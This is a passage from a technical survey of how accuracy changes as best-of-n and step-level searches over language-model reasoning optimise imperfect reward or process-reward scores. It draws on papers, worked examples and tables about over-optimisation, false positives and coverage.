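$$f(n)=0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.99^n.$$

Accuracy rises from 41% with one sample to 63% with three, falls to 29% with 25, and rises again to 95% with 300. It changes direction twice even though the true reward is bounded and never negative. The proof uses a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as $\theta$ grows, but the function in the proof changes with $\theta$.

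For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if $r(u)$ has a single peak. In that case, $f(n)$ crosses any given level no more often than $r(u)$ does, which is at most twice. So if traces become more accurate as their rank rises to some point and less accurate after it, the accuracy of best-of-n can't fall and then recover as $n$ grows. A single peak also makes it possible to search for the best $n$ with labelled samples, and the paper's method for hedging against errors in the score relies on this.

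The paper also gives a test for telling the four patterns apart. If true reward increases with rank at the very bottom and decreases at the very top, the test predicts that average true reward will rise and then fall as $n$ grows. But the condition at the bottom describes the limit as $n$ approaches 0, and a real search starts at $n = 1$. Suppose $r(u)$ rises linearly from 0 at rank 0 to 1 at rank 0.2, then falls linearly to 0 at rank 1. This meets both conditions, but average true reward drops from 0.5 with one sample to 0.4 with two. The predicted rise happens only when $n$ is below 1.

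Khalaf and colleagues' theorem doesn't make a decline inevitable, even though they call reward hacking inevitable, because steady improvement is one of their four patterns. In reinforcement learning, where an optimiser changes the policy instead of choosing among fixed samples, declines seem to be common but far from universal. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) generated many small artificial environments, such as grids for an agent to cross, and paired true rewards with imperfect proxies. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the environments and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

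Their explanation of the decline is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it from inside the solid improves both rewards at first. Once the optimiser reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward. The decline can therefore occur even without noise in the proxy, because the two rewards can conflict once the optimiser reaches a face.

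### When the search has to choose at every step

Best-of-n makes one choice, but a step-level search makes many, and each choice limits which solutions the search can still reach. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution at each step. The paper calls a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer.

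The analysis assumes that a PRM's score is the sum of the true value, a bounded systematic bias and normally distributed noise. The noise is independent between candidates and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for all of them at a given step. The analysis also assumes that the bound on the bias and $\sigma$ can shrink but not grow as the solution gets longer, on the grounds that early steps are harder to judge.

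Suppose a step has $a$ viable and $b$ non-viable candidates. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise, counting both value and bias. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the chance of choosing a non-viable candidate is at least

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^a\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^b\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. The first factor is the chance that the noise of every viable candidate stays below $\lambda$. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has noise above $\Gamma+\lambda$, which is enough to overcome even the largest lead. If both happen, a non-viable candidate wins.

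With one viable candidate, seven non-viable ones and $\Gamma/\sigma=2$, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a lower bound of 12% on the failure rate. If the viable candidate has the same lead over all seven, the actual rate is 29%, as in the earlier table, while a random choice would fail 87.5% of the time. The theorem therefore proves that noise causes some failures, but not that following the score is worse than ignoring it. Keeping the two highest-scoring candidates instead of one lowers the bound to about 5%, because failure then requires two non-viable candidates to pass the cutoff.

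Joo and Klabjan point out that generating more candidates makes a viable one more likely to be present, but also adds non-viable ones that might score highest by chance. Their bound doesn't show that the second effect can outweigh the first. If value plus bias is the same for all viable candidates, and is lower but also the same for all non-viable ones, the earlier argument for best-of-n applies, and a larger pool never lowers the chance of choosing a viable candidate.

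Bias in the score can make a larger pool worse. In a very large pool, every kind of candidate gets many draws of the noise, so the highest-scoring candidate will probably be of the kind with the highest value plus bias. Suppose a PRM overrates long, elaborate steps so much that some non-viable ones have a higher value plus bias than any viable step. As the pool grows, the search will eventually choose one of those almost every time. With a small pool, the search might avoid them because the pool might not contain any.

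The paper's other main result is that the risk of failure accumulates over steps. If every step has at least a 3% chance of losing the last viable partial solution, the search still has one after ten steps at most 74% of the time, and after thirty steps at most 40% of the time. This happens even if the risk at each step doesn't grow, and under the paper's assumption about noise it may well shrink. Early choices can still be the most dangerous, because the scores are noisiest then and the search can't recover a partial solution once it is discarded.

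An unguided generator accumulates errors too. If each step had a 10% chance of making the solution non-viable, only 4% of its thirty-step solutions would remain viable, so a search that cut the risk to 3% per step would be a large improvement. Compounding magnifies the effect of small differences in reliability, whether the search raises or lowers the risk.

The calculation also assumes that losses are permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of viability. A model can write a false step, correct it and still reach the right answer. Under a literal reading of the definition, almost every partial solution is viable, because some continuation could correct it. A more realistic definition would call a partial solution viable if the generator has a good chance of completing it correctly. But the search could then sometimes recover from a loss, so multiplying the survival rates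 would overstate the damage.

The calculation also assumes that the noise in each score is independent. Partial solutions in a beam often share most of their text, so a PRM that overrates one will probably overrate the others. Keeping several then gives less protection than the calculation suggests, since one mistake can raise the scores of a whole group of non-viable solutions. Joo and Klabjan treat such shared errors separately. Because of these errors, their proposed search, maximin, favours partial solutions that differ from one another.

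## What happens to accuracy as more complete solutions are sampled

To find out whether best-of-n over-optimises, researchers increase $n$ and record both the proxy score and the true quality of the chosen solution. This doesn't require new samples for every $n$. Suppose there are $N$ samples for a problem, in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and the $i$-th has true quality $g_i$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is

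$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i,$$

where the fraction is the chance that sample $i$ has the highest score in a random subset of $n$. As $n$ approaches $N$, the estimate depends on fewer and fewer samples, and at $n=N$ it depends on only one per problem. The right-hand end of the curve, where a decline would appear, is therefore the noisiest part.

### A reward model in place of human judges

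Asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth in their 2022 experiments. For each pair of answers to a general instruction, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated the answers, and $n$ went up to 60,000. As $n$ grew, the average gold score rose and then fell.

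Individual prompts can behave differently from the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers, ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

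### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

To compare results at different $n$, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of chosen answers differs from the generator's usual distribution. With the density $nu^{n-1}$ given earlier for the winner's rank $u$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

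with natural logarithms and no tied scores. It is 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. The formula doesn't involve the classifier, so choosing by a useless score gives the same KL as choosing by an excellent one. KL measures how strongly the search selects, whatever it selects for.

With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the average gain in gold score closely followed

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

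Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Setting the derivative $\alpha-2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The table applies the law to two invented proxies with $\alpha=1$.

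| Samples | $d$ | Gain if $\beta=0.2$ | Gain if $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling $\beta$ halves the peak gain and moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 12. With the better proxy, the gain declines very slowly after the peak because KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples.

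Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. In their experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and with larger proxies the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from the search than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

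More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although less consistently than larger proxies did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

### What a gold model can't show

A proxy that learns from a gold model can learn the gold model's mistakes. If both score longer answers higher regardless of quality, a search that finds ever longer answers will appear to succeed. The experiment measures only the harm caused by differences between the two models, so it can miss this length bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human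 judges.

The law also can't describe accuracy exactly, because its predicted losses grow without limit as $d$ increases, while accuracy must stay between zero and coverage.

### The number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design to study how much training data a proxy needs. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples.

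This peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a fit based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A fit based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the data weren't enough to tell whether it or $\sqrt{\log M}$ was better. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. As $M$ rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

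The paper derives the square root from a simple model in which the gold scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and they carry no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed what one would get by knowing the best of those answers. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain separately. Together they give

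$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise this bound. The bound doesn't say whether the actual gain then levels off or falls.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, KL is close to $\log n-1$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. The paper's matching construction guarantees gains based on $\sqrt M$ instead of $M$, which would justify only about three times as many samples.

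A reward model can generalise to answers it has never seen, which the simple model allows for only through $p$. The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each. Much of the improvement could have come from the wider range of prompts, so the result doesn't show how much a proxy would gain from more comparisons on the same prompts.

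### Declines on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics problems with known answers can be graded without a gold model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had already found that accuracy on GSM8K improved as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Their classifier and generator had 6 billion parameters each. They thought the wider search was finding wrong solutions that the classifier scored highly. They used 100 solutions in most of their other tests because this gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

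Letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy further. With 100 solutions, accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted, and with 3,200, when about the top 30 did.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that pairing a large generator with a small classifier worked much better than pairing a small generator with a large classifier. They suggest that the classifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. They don't identify the heuristics, so length is only one possibility.

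*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives more recent evidence of a decline. The paper proposes penalising the scores of unfamiliar responses. Its baseline was ordinary best-of-n with up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by a general preference model from the OpenAssistant project. With this baseline, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks mostly outside mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models from the Skywork series.

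In one GSM8K problem, Mandy owes 100 dollars at 2% interest a month and pays after three months, so she must pay 106 dollars. The reward model gave a high score to a response that set out the formula for simple interest but treated the monthly rate as a yearly one and got 105, and a low score to a correct response. Yu and colleagues argue from such cases that the model gives high scores to detailed explanation as if it were quality. The cases make this plausible, but they don't show how much of the decline in accuracy was due to length.

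Formatting may account for part of the fall in accuracy. Some high-scoring responses did not follow the prompt's required format for the final answer, and the evaluation seems to have marked them wrong even when they contained the right number. This could explain the 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard, where guessing would usually do better because many tasks have only a few possible answers. If so, the fall in accuracy overstates how often the scorer gave high scores to bad reasoning, though a scorer that gives high scores to responses without a readable answer is still a poor guide for the search.

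### A classifier that kept improving accuracy

In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) found no decline in accuracy on GSM8K as more solutions were sampled with a well-matched outcome reward model. Their generator, Dream-7B, is a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked text and gradually fills it in instead of writing from left to right. Best-of-n works as before, because it scores only finished texts. They trained the reward model on Dream's own finished solutions to GSM8K training problems, then used it to score 32 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems.

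The table also includes a weaker classifier, a PRM that reads text from left to right. The team trained it mainly to score partly masked solutions, but here they used it to choose among the same finished solutions.

| Samples | Coverage | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Left-to-right PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.14% | 43.14% | 43.14% | 43.14% |
| 2 | 57.77% | 55.88% | 43.14% | 42.68% |
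| 4 | 70.96% | 66.79% | 52.99% | 43.21% |
| 8 | 81.05% | 75.13% | 60.05% | 43.90% |
| 16 | 86.28% | 79.68% | 65.58% | 42.15% |
| 32 | 91.13% | 82.71% | 67.63% | 40.56% |

With the outcome reward model, accuracy rose with each increase in the number of samples and almost doubled overall, because the share of problems with at least one correct solution grew quickly enough to outweigh the model's extra misses. On those problems, the model chose a correct solution 97% of the time with two samples and 91% with 32. This decline is expected, since a problem that the generator solves only once in 32 attempts gives the model one correct solution to find among 31 wrong ones.

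Part of the classifier's gain may also come from choosing solutions formatted so that the grading rule can read their answers. Accuracy on single samples was 43.14% under this rule, but 54.28% under a looser one that takes the last number in the text as the answer. The researchers preferred the stricter rule because the looser one can pick up the wrong number.

### Why some curves fall and others don't

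The results of Zhan and colleagues don't contradict the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found, because a test with 32 samples can't rule out a decline at several hundred. In the older experiment, accuracy improved until 400 samples. In terms of KL, the diffusion experiment stopped at 2.5, while accuracy in the older one began to fall at about 5.0.

A decline can also begin much earlier. The left-to-right PRM lost accuracy after eight samples, and at 32 it did worse than a random choice, which was right about 43% of the time. The outcome reward model scored the same solutions, so the difference must come from the scores rather than the generator or the difficulty of the problems.

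Much of this PRM's failure came from computing its score from an average of its internal states over the whole solution. Its AUROC of 0.61 was better than guessing, but its highest scores still favoured wrong solutions. When Zhan and colleagues retrained it to use only the state at the last token, its AUROC rose to 0.73 and its accuracy at 32 samples rose from 40.56% to 50.64%. Accuracy then mostly increased with $n$.

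It also matters whether the classifier learned from finished solutions. Another PRM, which could read text in both directions, was right 42.84% of the time with eight samples and 65.35% with 32. The same design, retrained on finished solutions only, reached 75.40% and 82.79%, matching the outcome reward model. The original version's results also show why extrapolating from small $n$ is risky, because at eight samples it looked no better than random.

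A classifier may fail to transfer to other problems. When the team applied the GSM8K-trained outcome reward model to MATH-500, accuracy stayed between 6.1% and 7.5% at every $n$, while coverage rose from 6.9% to 54.1%. One would expect this if the score were unrelated to correctness among solutions to the same problem. Accuracy would fall only if the highest-scoring solutions were wrong more often than the generator's solutions are on average.

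Difficulty alone doesn't explain that failure. A version trained on 450 MATH problems reached 30.65% on MATH-500 with eight samples, although the team had also changed the sampling settings. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by about 10% of its peak value on GSM8K, 26% on MATH-500 and 90% on BigBench-Hard. Harder problems may well make declines worse, since fewer of the sampled solutions are correct and a wrong one is more likely to get the top score. But these benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

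The most consistent difference is how well the classifier's training matched its task. The outcome reward model learned from correct and incorrect solutions by the same generator to the same kind of problem. The OpenAssistant model learned what people prefer in general conversation, and selecting solutions by its scores led to a clear decline in accuracy. Accuracy can still fall at some values of $n$ when the match is good, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues, whose classifier was also trained on its own generator's solutions.

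### The ceiling set by false positives

Accuracy can also stop improving without falling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled computer programs until one passed the unit tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. They then used the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+ to check whether that program was really correct.

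A program that passed the smaller set but failed the larger one was a false positive. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the smaller set contained only whole numbers.

For one task, let $q$ be the chance that a sampled program passes and $\pi$ the chance that a passing program is correct. The probability of returning a correct program within $n$ attempts is

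$$\pi\left[1-(1-q)^n\right].$$

This rises towards $\pi$ and never falls. As with the accept-or-reject classifier described earlier, drawing more samples doesn't raise the share of accepted samples that are correct. So if $\pi=0.7$, accuracy on the task can't exceed 70%, even though coverage approaches 100%.

Weaker generators produced false positives at higher rates, which lowered the maximum accuracy they could reach. Even with unlimited attempts, a weaker model often could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. False positives also tended to be less readable than correct programs and followed the requested naming style less often. A preference for tidy code might therefore have helped this search, although a preference for polished explanations can mislead a search over mathematical reasoning.

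Stroebl and colleagues also report that the best number of attempts is often below 10. They gave a correct program a reward of 1, a false positive a penalty of $c$, and 0 if no program passed, so this result doesn't mean that accuracy falls after 10 attempts. With $c=4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. More attempts never hurt when there was no penalty for false positives, but when the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

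The reward can fall because later attempts mostly affect harder tasks. Easy tasks usually get a passing program within a few attempts, and a larger share of the passing programs for the remaining tasks are false positives. In an invented example, 60% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt at an easy task passes 80% of the time, and 99% of the passing programs are correct. Each attempt at a hard task passes 5% of the time, and only 40% of the passing programs are correct.

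| Attempts allowed | Correct | False positive | Nothing passes | Average reward if $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 2.9% | 38.5% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 65.8% | 10.2% | 23.9% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 75.3% | 24.5% | 0.2% | −0.23 |

Accuracy rises towards a ceiling of 75.4%, while the reward peaks at two attempts. An additional passing program is worth accepting only if its chance of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when $c=4$. The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with giving no answer. Stroebl and colleagues note that this harm varies by application but don't estimate it for any real one.

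Unit tests give every passing program the same result, so sampling more programs doesn't push the search towards unusual ones. Best-of-n with a learned score can lose accuracy it had already gained because it always returns the highest-scoring solution. If the search instead accepted the first solution above a fixed score, accuracy would level off but not fall, as it does with unit tests.

With the outcome reward model that Zhan and colleagues trained, accuracy still rose by three percentage points in the last doubling, from 16 to 32 samples. The experiment therefore ended too early to show whether accuracy would level off or fall with more samples.

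## What happens to accuracy when the score steers every step

A step-level search uses the score after every step and can't recover a partial solution it has discarded. If it discards the only good one early, accurate scores later don't help.

Yet steering can help most on long, hard problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the generator gets each one right half the time and can't repair an error. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is right, so best-of-8 succeeds 0.8% of the time, even if it always picks a correct solution when there is one. A search that writes eight candidates for each step, and always keeps a correct one when there is one, succeeds 96% of the time with about the same amount of text.

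Step-level search can beat best-of-8 even with an imperfect score. On the hard problem, it matches best-of-8 if it keeps a right step about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. On an easier problem, where the generator gets each step right 95% of the time, a single solution is right 60% of the time, and best-of-8 with a decent classifier might reach 90%. To match that, step-level search has to keep a right step 99% of the time. Using the same classifier to choose each step could therefore improve on best-of-8 for the hard problem but do worse for the easy one.

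*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this advantage. For its modified beam search, the main term in the bound on lost quality grows polynomially with the length of the answer, while comparable bounds for best-of-n can grow exponentially. However, the search prunes by the generator's own likelihood and uses a reward model only on complete answers, so the result doesn't cover pruning by a learned score that sometimes favours wrong steps. The theorem also assumes that the opening of the right answer is always more probable than any other text of the same length. This implies that the right token is the most likely one at every position, so a generator that always wrote its most likely token would already succeed.

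### How informative early scores are

Cinquin and colleagues measured how well the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicted whether a solution would end correctly. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Early scores were therefore less informative in these measurements, although the paper describes reliability as falling with reasoning depth.

Some of this fall would occur even with a perfect value model. Let $V_t$ be the true chance of success after step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The correlation between them is

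$$\rho_t=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}},$$

which can only rise as the solution gets longer and the outcome becomes more certain. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, with no recovery, it is 0.28 after the first step, 0.66 after the fifth and 1 at the end. The low correlation early on is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the PRM. The 0.5 near the end is more troubling, since the generator has by then written almost everything that determines the answer.

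The two correlations were also measured on different sets of solutions. Solutions in this study averaged about ten steps, so only the longer ones have a step ten places from the end, and these longer solutions probably belong to harder problems. Whatever the cause, a search that prunes early has less information.

Early scores can still be good enough for a single mild cut. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), the same PRM scored the openings of 64 traces, and only the best 16 continued. Accuracy held up across models and benchmarks, though openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. The test is not demanding, because if a fifth of the openings lead to a correct answer, a random 16 will include at least one more than 97% of the time. A beam search, by contrast, may make a cut of this size at every step.

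*PRM-BAS* (2025) applies PRMs to models that take images as well as text. Its PRM had a higher training loss on early steps, so the search starts with a wide beam that narrows as the solution progresses.

### Coverage falls behind repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They trained generators from two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They guided some searches with value models and others with PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, then measured the coverage of the solutions each method returned.

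On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by over 20 percentage points when each method returned one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind at only four solutions. At 32, search trailed by about 20 points with value models and nearly 30 with PRMs.

Search's initial lead is partly due to comparing the methods by the number of solutions they return, not the amount of text they generate. The search generates eight candidates at each step, so each solution it returns takes roughly as much text as eight independent ones. If both methods generated the same amount of text, the early lead would be smaller and search would fall behind sooner.

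The later deficit may partly reflect lost diversity. Suppose independent solutions to a problem are right 10% of the time, so that 32 of them have 97% coverage. Suppose also that a search raises the success rate to 60%, but its 32 solutions share the same opening and are either all right or all wrong, so its coverage is only 60%. If the system has to return a single answer, the search is right 60% of the time. Best-of-32 matches that only if the classifier picks a correct solution from 62% of the pools that contain one. A coverage deficit of 20 or 30 points therefore needn't mean an equal loss of accuracy.

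Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage rather than the accuracy of a selected answer. Coverage matters most when a reliable check can pick out any correct solution, as with formal proofs.

The table shows search's lead or deficit in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each difficulty level of MATH.

| Level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
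|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The small deficits on level 1 may just mean that both methods solve nearly everything there. When the team left level 5 out of the training data, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because the generator hadn't trained on level 5 either.

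### Good partial solutions that the search discards

Yu and colleagues also increased the number of candidates while keeping the number of surviving partial solutions at eight. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. To see why, they examined only the first round of selection, with up to 256 candidate first steps. They called a candidate valid if at least one of several continuations sampled from it reached the right answer.

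As the pool grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems where the classifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Lost diversity is a less likely explanation here, because keeping one valid candidate is enough. As shown earlier, random noise of equal size can't explain the falls. The highest scores must have gone disproportionately to bad first steps.

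The team then traced the causes of failure in whole searches guided by value models, which generated 64 candidates a round and kept eight. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator produced at least one valid partial solution at some step, but the search kept no valid ones. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. The team didn't repeat this analysis for PRMs.

These percentages may understate how good the classifiers are, because the test for validity is generous. On MATH, each of the 64 candidates in a round got 16 continuations, for a total of 1,024. If each continuation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the round would still contain a "valid" candidate 64% of the time, and a classifier would hardly be wrong to rank that candidate low.

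Selection failures were also most common where valid candidates were rare, as expected with any imperfect score. Choosing eight of 64 candidates at random would miss every valid one 87.5% of the time if only one were valid, but only 32% of the time if eight were.

### Accuracy compared with best-of-n

Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers, so lost coverage affects their results only if it leads to a wrong answer being chosen. They used the same generator, PRM and 23 problem sets as in their comparison of aggregation rules. The p-values are for the difference from best-of-8, which chose the solution whose last step scored highest.

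| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – |
| Beam search, four partial solutions | 71.9% | 0.189 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.043 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 0.039 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 |

None of the searches improved on best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. Greedy search, which keeps only the top candidate at each step, did no better with 20 candidates than with six. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so there was room to improve.

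Monte Carlo tree search has the same mean accuracy as greedy search with 20 candidates but a very different p-value. The test ranks the differences across problem sets, so large losses on a few sets affect the p-value less than they affect the mean. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which were more informative than the scores of unfinished ones. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. It completed far fewer solutions than the other methods, which may explain much of its poor result.

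The tree searches also returned solutions with fewer steps and tokens than best-of-8 did. These shorter solutions brought no gain in accuracy, even though shorter solutions to the same problem tend to be right more often.

Joo and Klabjan got mixed results when they guided two small generators with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME. With a budget of 16 (complete solutions for best-of-n, candidates per round for beam search), beam search beat best-of-n in one of eight comparisons, by 0.1 points, and lost six. With a budget of 64, it won four, all with Phi-3.5-mini as the generator, and lost three.

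Beam search became more accurate in all eight cases when the budget rose from 16 to 64. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, while that of best-of-n rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. This is the opposite of the pattern in Yu's coverage results, although the AIME comparisons use only 30 problems a year.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Beam search's accuracy fell from 71% to about 62% with a noise standard deviation of 1, and to about 59% with a standard deviation of 3. (Another passage in the paper gives 76% as the accuracy without noise.) The PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, so noise of this size makes selection almost random. The PRM's guidance therefore helped beam search solve about 12 more problems in 100, even though guided beam search often failed to beat best-of-n.

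### The choice of scorer

Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two different scorers on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was Math-Shepherd's PRM. The other was perplexity, which is lower when the generator assigns its own text a higher probability, and lower perplexity counted as a better score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when moving from a single sample to a beam of four partial solutions.

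| Generator | PRM | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +8.9 | −3.9 |

With the PRM, the widest beam was the most accurate for all three generators. Mistral's accuracy fell from 50.8% with a beam of two to 47.9% with a beam of three, then reached 51.2%, but the standard errors are over three points, so the dip may be chance. The drops with perplexity are also uncertain. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.4 points, but the two accuracies being compared have standard errors of 1.3 and 3.4 points.

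These gains don't show that steering beats choosing among complete solutions, because the comparison is with one sample rather than best-of-16, and a beam of four generates 16 candidates at each step. They also don't rule out a decline with wider beams, since four was the widest tested. At that width, running one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single graphics processor.

The results fit the paper's extreme-value theory, but they don't test its formula for the largest useful pool. Testing the formula would require measuring the quality gap and the noise beforehand. Dalal and colleagues instead inferred the limits from the accuracy curves.

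One suggested warning sign is a small margin between the two highest scores. When Mistral answered high-school biology questions with perplexity as the score, a beam of four lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 59.7%, and the margin was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one selection, the search chose a wrong path over a correct one by a margin of 0.009. However, a small margin can also mean that the top two candidates are equally good.

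### Repetitive and very short solutions

Some early tests of step-level search showed signs of over-optimisation. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sampled solutions to MATH problems from PaLM 2, a Google model, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. Both methods chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote.

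The team sorted the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while best-of-n didn't. On the next two, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest group nothing helped much. This agrees with the arithmetic at the start of the section, where steering had more to gain on the hard problem and needed more accurate scores on the easy one. Yu's coverage deficits instead grow with difficulty, but repeated sampling also has more coverage to gain on problems it rarely solves at first.

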